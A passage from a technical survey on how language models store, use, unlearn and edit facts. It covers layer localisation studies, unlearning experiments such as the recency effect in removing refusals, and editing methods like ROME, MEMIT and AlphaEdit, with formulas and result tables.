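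Some of the disagreement is only about wording. The first 24 layers in Feng and colleagues' study make up three-quarters of the network. They include the lowest third, which Zhang and colleagues consider useful for reasoning, and many of the middle layers that Zhang and colleagues consider useless for it. The two studies agree that a fact needed for the first step can be in the lower part of the network.

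Dai and colleagues' results conflict with the others less than they seem to, because their experiments moved activations and did not reset or freeze any weights. An activation taken from one layer also carries what lower layers added, so the weights that supplied the answer may be much further down, possibly in the lowest third of the layers. The experiments show where in the forward pass the information can be useful, but not which weights hold it.

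The findings still conflict on where a new fact must be stored for the model to use it in the second step. For the mayor questions, Feng and colleagues found that these facts had to be in the last eight layers. Zhang and colleagues' two-step questions also end with a new fact, about a city's famous animal, yet their models could answer them with the new weights in only the lowest third of the layers. The number of new facts can't explain this difference, because the model still has to use the second fact after the first, even when the first is also new.

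The training text more likely decides whether the model can reason with a fact. A model can learn "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" in any layer, since the sentence ends with the answer. In the indirect passages, the model has to identify Copperton and then find its color, so recalling the capital in the last layers would be too late. Training on these passages therefore gives the model practice in using a fact for a further step, and favors learning the fact low enough in the network to do so. This would explain why indirect passages shifted knowledge downward. It is less clear how both steps of a question fit into the lowest third of the layers. None of the three studies trained separate groups of layers on indirect passages, which would be the most direct test.

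Differences in scoring explain some of the gap in success rates, but not the difference in layers. Feng and colleagues' model only had to rank the right language above the others on a list, whereas Dai and colleagues required an exact answer. Feng and colleagues also taught their model only twenty facts, and combined each with one it already knew from pretraining. So it is not surprising that their model did so well after training on direct statements, while Zhang and colleagues' models struggled to combine two new facts.

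The freezing and resetting experiments suggest that a fact stored in the wrong layers can be useless for a particular kind of reasoning, even if the model recalls it perfectly. But training the right layers is not enough to make a fact usable. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the layers that had held the usable facts, the model still learned mostly word associations.

### How earlier training makes new facts usable

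To reason with a new fact, a model also needs a way to use it. Feng and colleagues propose that models learn this in pretraining, when they read the consequences of facts they have already learned. A model that knows where someone lives and then reads what language the people around them speak can either memorize the second fact separately or learn to derive it from the first. If the model reads the consequence first, its weights don't yet contain the fact it would need to derive it.

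Researchers tested this with invented relations. They paired each city with an animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger" because Tokyo's animal was the tiger. They trained copies of OLMo-7b on sentences about 80 people in one of three orders: all the "dax" sentences first, all the "wug" sentences first, or both mixed together. They then taught each copy only the "dax" sentences for 20 new people and tested it on the matching "wug" sentences.

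All three copies had learned their training sentences, but the copy that had seen the consequences first did much worse on the new people. The other two had learned a way to get from a city to its animal that also worked for new people. The copy trained on consequences first still generalized slightly, so there must be another mechanism, which Feng and colleagues have not identified.

An experiment on the weights supports this account. Feng and colleagues took the weight change from the second stage of training, in which the model learned the consequences after the facts, and added it to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. That copy then ranked an average of 1.13 wrong animals above the right one, down from 9.13. A similar transplant from a model trained on the consequences alone gave 8.38. The weight change therefore contained a general way of getting from cities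 to animals, not just the answers for particular people. It also carried over some of the old answers, and more of them in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which seem to have relied more on memorizing.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that varied training text makes stored facts easier to extract. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people and tested them on the other half. When each biography appeared in only one version, the models could recite it but answered almost none of the test questions, however the researchers fine-tuned them. When the biographies appeared in several wordings or with their sentences in different orders, accuracy rose sharply. Varying only some people's biographies also improved accuracy on questions about the others. Similarly, Jang and colleagues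 later found that practice with other facts made invented capitals easier to recall.

Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to where the facts could be read from the activations. After training on varied versions of each biography, an almost linear classifier could read a person's birthplace or employer from the activations at their name. After training on a single version, the information was spread over other words in the biography, so a question containing only the name lacked the context the model used when it learned the text. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also worked, even with a single version of each biography. The model then answered questions about the other half with 86.6% accuracy.

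*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, October 2026) tested whether the same kind of readability matters for knowledge that a model acquired from ordinary text. Mehri and Schütze started from relations the models already knew, such as the continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then taught the models some of the new pairs as details from a fictional novel, without mentioning continents. A model that had learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab was then asked for Munich's emblem. To answer correctly, it had to use what it already knew about where the two cities are.

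Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a linear classifier could read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's vector for each place. This classifier computes one weighted sum per possible answer and picks the highest. Across 70 relations, its accuracy strongly predicted how often the fine-tuned model gave the right animal for places it had not been trained on. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights. It remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after accounting for the number of answers and training examples, how common the subjects are in text, and how well the model recalled the original relation.

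Recall alone was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. Every model learned all of its training pairs perfectly, so the models differed in what they could do with those pairs. The result is consistent with the revised theory of complementary learning systems, in which a network quickly learns about a new animal that fits a category it already represents well.

Mehri and Schütze's study doesn't settle which layers should hold a new fact. They chose the best layer for their classifier separately for each relation, and they tested whether new labels spread to similar subjects, not whether the model could chain two facts. They also didn't make a relation more readable and check whether generalization improved, so some other property of the relation could explain both its readability and the generalization.

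The models' mistakes are further evidence, though, that fine-tuning uses the structure the classifier reads. If a model gives Munich the zebra, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. The classifier's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the wrong answers among the subjects. The original model's own top three answers accounted for only 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

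## Are recently learned things easier to remove than old ones?

In the most direct test so far, the material that a model had learned last was usually the slowest to remove. The analogy with the brain suggests the opposite, since damage to the hippocampus wipes out recent memories and spares older ones. But the hippocampus is a separate store, while ordinary fine-tuning puts new knowledge into the same weights as the old. Engineers usually remove knowledge from those weights by training the model further. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by shifting the weights in the direction that increases the error on the forget set, which is the material to be removed.

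### The retrained model as a target

The natural standard for an unlearned model is a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone, and matching that model is known as retrain equivalence. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, define it with a distance between the unlearned model θᵤ and the retrained model θᵣ, averaged over m test inputs:

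d(θᵤ, θᵣ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖prediction of θᵤ for xᵢ − prediction of θᵣ for xᵢ‖²

Retrain equivalence holds if d is no larger than some small tolerance ε.

Retraining a large model for every removal request is too expensive. Many practical methods instead use only gradients computed on the forget set, an approach Yu and colleagues call local unlearning. A local method starts from the model's current weights and does not account for the order in which the model learned things. Yu and colleagues asked whether such a method can match the retrained model regardless of that order.

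They proved that it can't in linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and another on B and then on A. Each stage minimizes

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

where X holds the inputs, y the right answers and θ_prev the weights from the previous stage. The last term keeps the model from moving too far from what it learned before. Because each stage partly overwrites the previous one, the two orders almost certainly produce different weights.

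Both models then undergo gradient ascent on the same k forget examples, with inputs X_U and learning rate η. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights at the start, the difference after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) X_Uᵀ X_U

The gradient is proportional to the error, so gradient ascent moves a model more the larger its error already is. Suppose two models have errors of 1.00 and 1.01 on a single forget example, and each step multiplies an error by 1.1. After 50 steps, the errors are about 117.4 and 118.6, and the gap has grown from 0.01 to about 1.2. Ordinary training with the same step size would multiply each error by 0.9, so the gap would shrink.

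For the models' predictions on test data, Yu and colleagues proved that after enough steps

d(θ_AB, θ_BA) ≥ c (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

Here c and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the forget set and the initial difference, and c also depends on the test data. Once the two models are far enough apart, they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

The theorem is only a limited objection to unlearning. In this setting, gradient ascent makes errors grow without limit, so running it long enough would ruin almost any model. The theorem also compares both models with a single retrained model, even though retraining in stages would give results that depend on the order. And it doesn't predict which order makes removal harder. The theorem's practical importance depends on what happens to language models in the first few steps of unlearning.

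### Four training orders

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on four datasets in turn. One taught them to follow instructions, one contained facts about fictitious authors, and one contained math problems. The fourth, the forget set, paired 4,500 unsafe questions with refusals that all began in nearly the same way. The other three datasets always came in the same order, while the forget set came first, second, third or last.

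The researchers then tried to remove the refusals with three local methods. Besides gradient ascent, they used negative preference optimization (NPO), which pushes less hard as a response becomes unlikely compared with the original model, and SimNPO, a variant that doesn't need the original model for comparison. The forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of the standard refusal and 20 rephrasings of it. After one pass of gradient ascent, the scores were:

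| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

In Llama 1B, a score of 5.34 means that refusals became about 200 times less likely, while 0.18 means they became about a sixth less likely. In Qwen 14B, the refusals learned last became more likely. The scores for the two largest models are not directly comparable with the others, because Yu and colleagues halved the learning rate when unlearning in those models.

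The refusals learned last were the hardest to remove (they had the lowest forget score) in 13 of 15 comparisons across all three methods, a pattern Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. Both exceptions were Qwen models unlearned with SimNPO. In Qwen 1.5B, refusals learned first were the hardest to remove, and in Qwen 14B, those learned first and second were both harder to remove than those learned last. Removal did not get steadily easier with age, since refusals learned first were sometimes easier and sometimes harder to remove than those learned second or third.

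The order of training also affected what else the models lost. For Llama 13B and Qwen 14B, the change in math accuracy after unlearning differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. In Qwen 1.5B, the recency effect appeared with two learning-rate schedules and at every learning rate tested. In Llama, it appeared only at the higher rates. At the highest rate, the Qwen model that had learned the refusals last was both the slowest to lose them and the one that lost most of its other knowledge.

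One likely reason is that a model gives very high probability to what it has just learned. In the associative memory that explained interference, training steps shrink as the probability of the learned answer approaches 1. Gradient ascent takes the same steps in the opposite direction, so it starts very slowly on such an answer. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that the last stage leaves the model especially well fitted to the forget set. Later stages may also have weakened refusals learned earlier by disturbing the weights that produce them. But high probability can't fully explain the effects of order, because in both Llama 1B and Llama 8B, two models that began with nearly identical predictions still diverged during unlearning.

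The order of training can also affect how far removal spreads to other wordings. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model with three billion weights on 40 unsafe prompts with two wordings of a compliant answer and one refusal, in all six possible orders. They then used gradient ascent to remove one of the compliant wordings. That wording became unlikely in all six orders. The other compliant wording also became unlikely, but only in the two orders where the model had learned the target wording first.

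None of this tests facts directly. A fact like John Doe's city may behave differently, because thousands of refusals with the same opening are closer to a single habit than to thousands of separate pieces of knowledge. Another limitation is that all the training used low-rank adapters.

### Repetition

A model may have learned one fact from a single page and another from thousands. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether this matters for removal. They trained four small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. For a third of the other half, the biographies appeared ten times as often as everyone else's, in varied wordings. By the end of training, the models correctly answered about 80% of questions about people in this other half, whether their biographies were frequent or rare.

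The researchers then unlearned one attribute at a time, such as people's employers, by training only on the questions. In the smallest model, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the questions to below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete a biography, it kept about 20 percentage points more of its accuracy for the frequent biographies than for the rare ones, a difference that testing only the questions would not have shown.

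This gap between frequent and rare biographies appeared at every model size, and also with SimNPO. Larger models also kept more of the biographies overall, even as they stopped answering the questions. The exception was training the models to reply "I don't know". Models trained this way still completed over 98% of the biographies in both groups, so the method left nearly all the knowledge in place.

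Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. They counted how often a country and its capital, or a book and its author, appeared within 200 tokens of each other, and chose groups of facts whose counts differed at least a hundredfold. When removal damaged other abilities by a similar amount, the model kept more of the frequent facts. Even when it stopped giving a frequent answer, its confidence that the answer was true stayed at 99% or more of the original level. Common facts differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how many other facts they are connected to, so the biographies are better evidence that repetition itself matters. In that experiment, the frequent and rare biographies were mixed throughout training, so the difference can't be due to how recently they were learned.

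### Training long past memorization

Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, argue that very long training can make knowledge easier to remove, the opposite of what we would expect if repetition makes removal harder. Some networks memorize their training examples, show little progress for a long time, and then suddenly become much better at new examples, which is called grokking. Liang and Li trained image classifiers for about 500,000 steps and compared each network after the jump with its best earlier version. They then tried to remove 15% or 50% of the training images in two of the ten classes.

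The clearest result came from a deep network called a ResNet and a method that adds noise to the weights most important for the forget set. With 15% of the images to remove, the network's accuracy was as follows:

| | Images to forget | Retained images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, before unlearning | 86% | 79% | 74% |
| Earlier version, after unlearning | 84% | 77% | 72% |
| Grokked version, before unlearning | 100% | 100% | 81% |
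| Grokked version, after unlearning | 80% | 99% | 81% |

The grokked network ended up about as accurate on the images it was meant to forget as on images it had never seen, roughly as you would expect of a network retrained without the images to be forgotten. It kept almost everything else it had learned.

Liang and Li found a plausible reason in the gradients. Before grokking, the ResNet's gradients for the images to forget and the images to retain pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 means identical directions. Any update that worsened performance on one group would therefore have worsened it on the other. After grokking, the similarity was 0.426, which fits the overlap account of interference.

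Other comparisons were less favorable to grokking. With a different method, the grokked ResNet lost 10 points of accuracy on retained images, while the earlier version lost less than one. The grokked network still came out ahead, partly because it had started much higher. In a simpler network, the methods badly damaged both versions, and the grokked one's accuracy on new images fell from 65% to 29% or less when 15% of the images were to be removed. Grokking also took five to six times as much training. Liang and Li present it as a way to study what makes removal easier, not as a recommendation.

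Their evidence from language models compares examples learned early in training with examples learned late. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on facts about fictitious authors for 100 passes, but the model as a whole never grokked. They instead called an example "locally grokked" if the model's error on it hardly fell after pass 20, meaning the model had learned it early. These examples were easier to remove than those learned late, with every method and every forget-set size. After gradient ascent on 50 examples, a score for how much of the text could still be extracted fell from 0.60 to 0.34 for the early examples and to 0.52 for the late ones.

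This fits the recency effect at least as well as it fits grokking, because the examples that resisted removal were those the model had mastered most recently. But examples that a model learns early may also be easier, perhaps because their answers are more predictable. Location may matter too. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) reports that a language model relied mainly on shallower connections for examples that were easy to unlearn and on deeper connections for hard ones.

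### Later training is a different threat

Knowledge that resists deliberate removal may still be easily lost when the model learns something else. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model with four billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another. After the last fact, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 if each fact had been trained by repeating the same statement, and 46% if each had been trained with 24 varied examples.

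The varied examples did not protect the facts they taught. O'Neill and colleagues showed this by training 24 facts in one of the two ways, each followed by the same ten later facts, also trained in one of the two ways. They then tested the model on the original fact:

| Training of the original fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

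How well the model retained a fact depended on how it learned later facts. How it had learned the original fact made no clear difference. Reducing the overlap between the changes for different facts didn't clearly help either. Accuracy on earlier facts was 46.7% with a penalty that cut the overlap between successive adapters by more than half, and 44.4% without it.

Frequency in the original training data may also matter less for forgetting during fine-tuning than for deliberate unlearning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 codes for biological terms that a model already knew before fine-tuning. At any given point, the model was 90% less likely to lose a code if the fine-tuning data included it. How common a term was in general text did not significantly predict which codes the model lost. Krishnan and colleagues, in contrast, found that frequency clearly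 helps facts survive deliberate unlearning. With only 43 codes, though, the 2026 study could easily have missed a moderate effect of frequency.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that further fine-tuning tends to undo a model's smaller, later training stage before it undoes what the model learned in pretraining. So a behavior can resist gradient ascent without resisting further fine-tuning. For example, a newly trained refusal may barely respond to a short run of gradient ascent, yet fade quickly when the model is fine-tuned on other things.

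Neither route reliably returns the weights to their previous values. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, models that failed every question about a fact trained by repetition still kept a median of 69% of the increase in the log-probability of its statement. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar trace in a model trained on positive film reviews and then trained back until its behavior score returned to its starting value. The model still assigned those reviews a slightly higher probability than the original model did, and the difference was larger when the first stage of training was longer.

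### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

*PreUnlearn* (2026) distinguishes two designs for unlearning experiments. In one, researchers fine-tune a model on new facts and then remove some of them. In the other, they remove knowledge the model acquired in pretraining. The first design is easier to control, but real removal requests will often concern knowledge from pretraining.

*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) compared removing recent and older knowledge from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and text. Removing what the model had learned about 50 invented people in fine-tuning lowered its score on a general test by at most about 10%, while removing what it had learned about 20 celebrities in pretraining lowered the score by over 90%. The size of this difference may be misleading, because the paper mentions using low-rank adapters only for the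 invented people, and adapters limit how much unlearning can change the model.

A better-matched comparison also found that recently learned knowledge is easier to remove. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) paired real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with invented ones, and used adapters and the same settings for both. With NPO, two image-and-text models lost most of the fine-tuned knowledge within the first pass over the forget set, while the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, some of which removed almost nothing or severely damaged the model.

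Chew and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. If a model learned a fact in fine-tuning, there is an earlier version of the model without it, and subtracting the weight change restores that version exactly. Relative to that version, removal costs nothing. For pretrained knowledge there is no such version to go back to, and they prove that under certain assumptions the loss of other knowledge is at least

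μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

Here γ is how far the score for the target knowledge has to fall, and K is the most that this score can change per unit of movement in the weights, so the weights have to move at least γ/K. The number μ sets how quickly other knowledge degrades as the weights move, and ε₀ is how much that knowledge could improve at first. The proof requires μ to be large enough for the degradation to outweigh the improvement.

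This result depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that moving the weights in any direction harms other knowledge. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and it is close to what they want to prove. Going back to the earlier version also deletes everything else the model learned in the same fine-tuning. And gradient ascent doesn't retrace the path that training took, so even if the new knowledge can be removed without harming older knowledge, an unlearning method may not find the way to do it.

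These results don't necessarily contradict the recency effect, even though the invented people and landmarks were the last things the models had learned. Yu and colleagues compared stages of fine-tuning with one another and never tried to remove anything from pretraining. Material from the latest stage could be harder to remove than material from earlier stages, but still easier to remove than well-known facts from pretraining.

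It is also unclear whether pretrained facts are hard to remove because they are old. Researchers choose celebrities and landmarks that the model recognizes reliably, and these probably appeared in thousands of different texts and images in its training data. According to Krishnan and colleagues' results, that repetition alone would make them harder to remove. To separate the effects of age and repetition, researchers would have to compare rare facts from pretraining with facts repeated just as rarely in fine-tuning.

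At least one method has also had success with pretrained knowledge. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) trains the model so that the forget set produces the same activations as questions the model normally declines to answer. Activations from harmful questions and from unverifiable ones worked equally well for pretrained knowledge, but those from harmful questions worked better for fine-tuned knowledge. However, a model can learn to decline questions while its weights still store the facts.

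## Does editing a fact work best where the fact is stored?

Engineers who want to correct a fact rather than remove it can use knowledge editing. The best-known methods, called locate-then-edit, find the layers that hold a fact and change weights there. This approach assumes that an edit works best where the model stores the fact.

### Changing one value in one matrix

The standard edit is rank-one model editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to test their idea that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact. ROME changes only the second matrix of one feed-forward layer. It treats that matrix as a single associative memory, like the one that explained interference, whereas Geva and colleagues had described it as a list of separate values. The matrix W turns a key k, which depends on the fact's subject, into a value v. Training has made WK roughly equal to V,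 where the columns of K are all the existing keys and the columns of V are their values.

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the edit needs a key k* for the Space Needle and a value v* that leads to "Paris". To get the key, Meng and colleagues run the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, and average the vector that enters W at the name's last token. To get the value, they search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when they insert it at the same token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

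The new matrix Ŵ has to produce v* for k* while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

Before the edit, W is the best fit to the old pairs, which means that WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. The constraint adds one term to this equation, so that ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and therefore

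Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The second formula follows from the requirement that Ŵk* = v*. Its numerator is the gap between the value the engineer wants and the value the matrix gives now. The whole change is one column times one row, so it has rank one and responds to a single input direction. For any other key k, it adds this fraction of the gap:

(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

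C measures how heavily existing keys use each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text because no list of a model's keys exists. Suppose that keys have only two components, that C has diagonal entries 100 and 1 and zeros elsewhere, and that k* = (1, 1). Without C⁻¹, an old key (1, 0) would receive half of the change. With C⁻¹, it receives about 1%. A key of (0, 1) would receive 99%, but very few old facts have keys like that. ROME can't remove the overlap between new and old keys, but it shifts the edit toward directions that old keys rarely use.

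Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as the one about the Space Needle. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original answer in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases on rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also taught the model the new answers, but lowered this score to 40.4%. ROME's edits generalized best when made in the middle layers, near the peak in causal tracing, and Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that those layers store the facts.

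### Many facts at once

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* extends the idea to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, usually layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024). It also no longer requires an exact match for the new facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the objectives of ROME and MEMIT. MEMIT minimizes the errors on new and old facts together, which gives

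Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to the matrix, K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, K₀ holds those of old facts, and R holds the differences between the target and current values. The inverse again steers the change away from heavily used directions, but the update balances storing new facts against preserving old ones, so a large set of new facts can still outweigh the old ones.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced this compromise with a strict rule that edits may only use directions that the old keys don't. They compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are the independent directions in which the old keys vary, and keep only those with eigenvalues of at most 0.01, meaning that old keys hardly use them. If Û holds these eigenvectors as columns, then P = ÛÛᵀ projects any change onto them. Ignoring the small remainder,

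ΔPK₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The matrix therefore gives the same values for the old keys, however large the edit is. The full solution also protects the keys K_p of earlier edits:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, the scores on CounterFact were:

| | Prefers new answer | Prefers it when rephrased | Right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
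| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did far better than the other two, but accuracy on similar subjects still fell by more than 20 points. The guarantee covers only the keys in K₀, which come from a sample of 100,000 facts. A neighboring fact may have a key that the sample doesn't represent well. AlphaEdit's advantage also depends on the model, since MEMIT already reached 98.6% on the new answers in GPT-J.

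### Comparing tracing with editing, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers that ROME and MEMIT don't normally edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Hase and colleagues edited each fact in nine different layers and scored the result by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

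edit success = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

The tracing score was the share of the right answer's lost probability that was recovered by restoring the clean outputs of five neighboring feed-forward layers. If edits work best where the model stores the fact, the tracing score and the edit's success should rise together. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13. In most other layers, it was close to zero.

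The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. The tracing score alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. So an engineer would do better to edit every fact at the same good layer than to trace each one.

In this comparison, there was little variation for tracing to explain, because ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing didn't help even with erasing a fact, where knowing the fact's location should be most useful. The clearest link appeared when they fine-tuned the model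 to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that closely imitates the tracing procedure.

### Overriding a fact without changing it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, without changing the weights that store the original answer.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found strong evidence for this. Using 3,000 edits, they searched for a single set of positions in the edited matrix where setting the weights to zero would bring back the original answers, then tested it on 1,700 other edits. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the matrix made the original answer more likely than the new one again for 83% of the ROME edits used in the search and 82% of the others. Across ROME and MEMIT and three models, the figure for edits not used in the search was between 68% and 82%.

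Subtracting an edit's rank-one change restores the old matrix exactly, so it isn't surprising that the edit can be reversed. But removing the weights at the same set of positions also reversed edits to facts that had played no part in choosing those positions, so the remaining weights must still have held the original answers. Holmov and colleagues also found that edits made models unusually confident. GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 4.5%, but after ROME it gave the new answers 87%. Attention in later layers focused heavily on the edited signal, and removing the chosen weights stopped this. When Holmov and colleagues blocked those positions before editing, the success rate of edits fell from 98% to 38%.

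*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reports that adding a prefix to the prompt was enough to produce a similar recovery in models edited with MEMIT. The prefix reduced the edit's contribution, and support for the original answer then grew again through the later layers.

Hase and colleagues' other explanation is that tracing shows where activations carry information about the right answer, while editing shows where a change can produce a different one. The results are therefore evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit, but they don't show whether a better map of the weights would help.

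A successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited place is special. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* for truthfulness, which is a general behavior and not a single fact. They started with 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen because a simple classifier could use their activations to tell true answers from false ones. A standard intervention worked much better on these heads than on random ones. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well, so the original heads' apparent advantage had come mostly from a poor method of editing the others. They also tried editing single heads chosen at random, and five of the 24 matched fine-tuning across all the heads.

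Some researchers now skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgments in language models, applies ROME at the default layer supplied by a software library.

### Consequences that don't follow

If a model is edited to say that John Doe lives in Paris instead of Tokyo, it should also say that people in his city speak French. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such changes ripple effects and finds that the main editing methods often fail to produce them. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that even "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and its reverse, "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", need separate edits.

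Holmov and colleagues attribute the failures to overriding, which leaves the original fact in place for the model to use on related questions. Another possible reason is that ROME chooses v* to make the model say "Paris" after a particular kind of prompt, which doesn't guarantee that later layers can use the result to find "French". The edit may also be in too early a layer. To name the mayor of the city with the Senso-ji temple, a model first has to identify Tokyo, and in Feng and colleagues' experiments new facts about mayors helped little with such questions unless they were stored in the last eight layers.

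Some methods avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged. *COMPKE* (2025), a benchmark of complex questions about edited facts, describes one called MeLLo, which keeps edits in a searchable store. The model breaks a question into steps and checks at each step whether the store contains a relevant edit. For example, once it has written "Tokyo", it can look up the city's new mayor.

### Thousands of edits

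Edits also degrade as engineers add more to the same model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made edits to GPT-J one at a time and found that the model's recall of facts about similar subjects steadily declined. The model lost almost three times fewer earlier edits with MEMIT than with ROME. A software bug caused part of ROME's problem. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a corrected version that uses the averaged key throughout the formula makes changes about ten times smaller and no longer causes sudden collapse.

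AlphaEdit should hold up better, because it protects both old facts and earlier edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed its main scores after 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The share of edits for which the model preferred the new answer was:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
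| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

The test compares only two answers, so scores near 50% are no better than chance. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the edits use up the directions that old facts leave free. That would explain the fall, but not why GPT-J recovered almost completely, and they can't rule out an error in the evaluation. General ability declined too. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. After only 2,000 edits, the models' longer answers were often incoherent, though the published code, rather than the edits, may have been the cause.

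AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, where it left the preference for new answers below 50% after 2,000 edits. Gemma 2 rescales each feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the running sum, so later layers may not receive the value that AlphaEdit writes.

Engineers can instead keep edits out of the original weights. *MEMOIR* (2025) describes two methods that do this. GRACE stores edits in a table of keys and values, and WISE writes them to a side memory. Both resemble the separate fast store in complementary learning systems theory.

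### Training on documents about the fact

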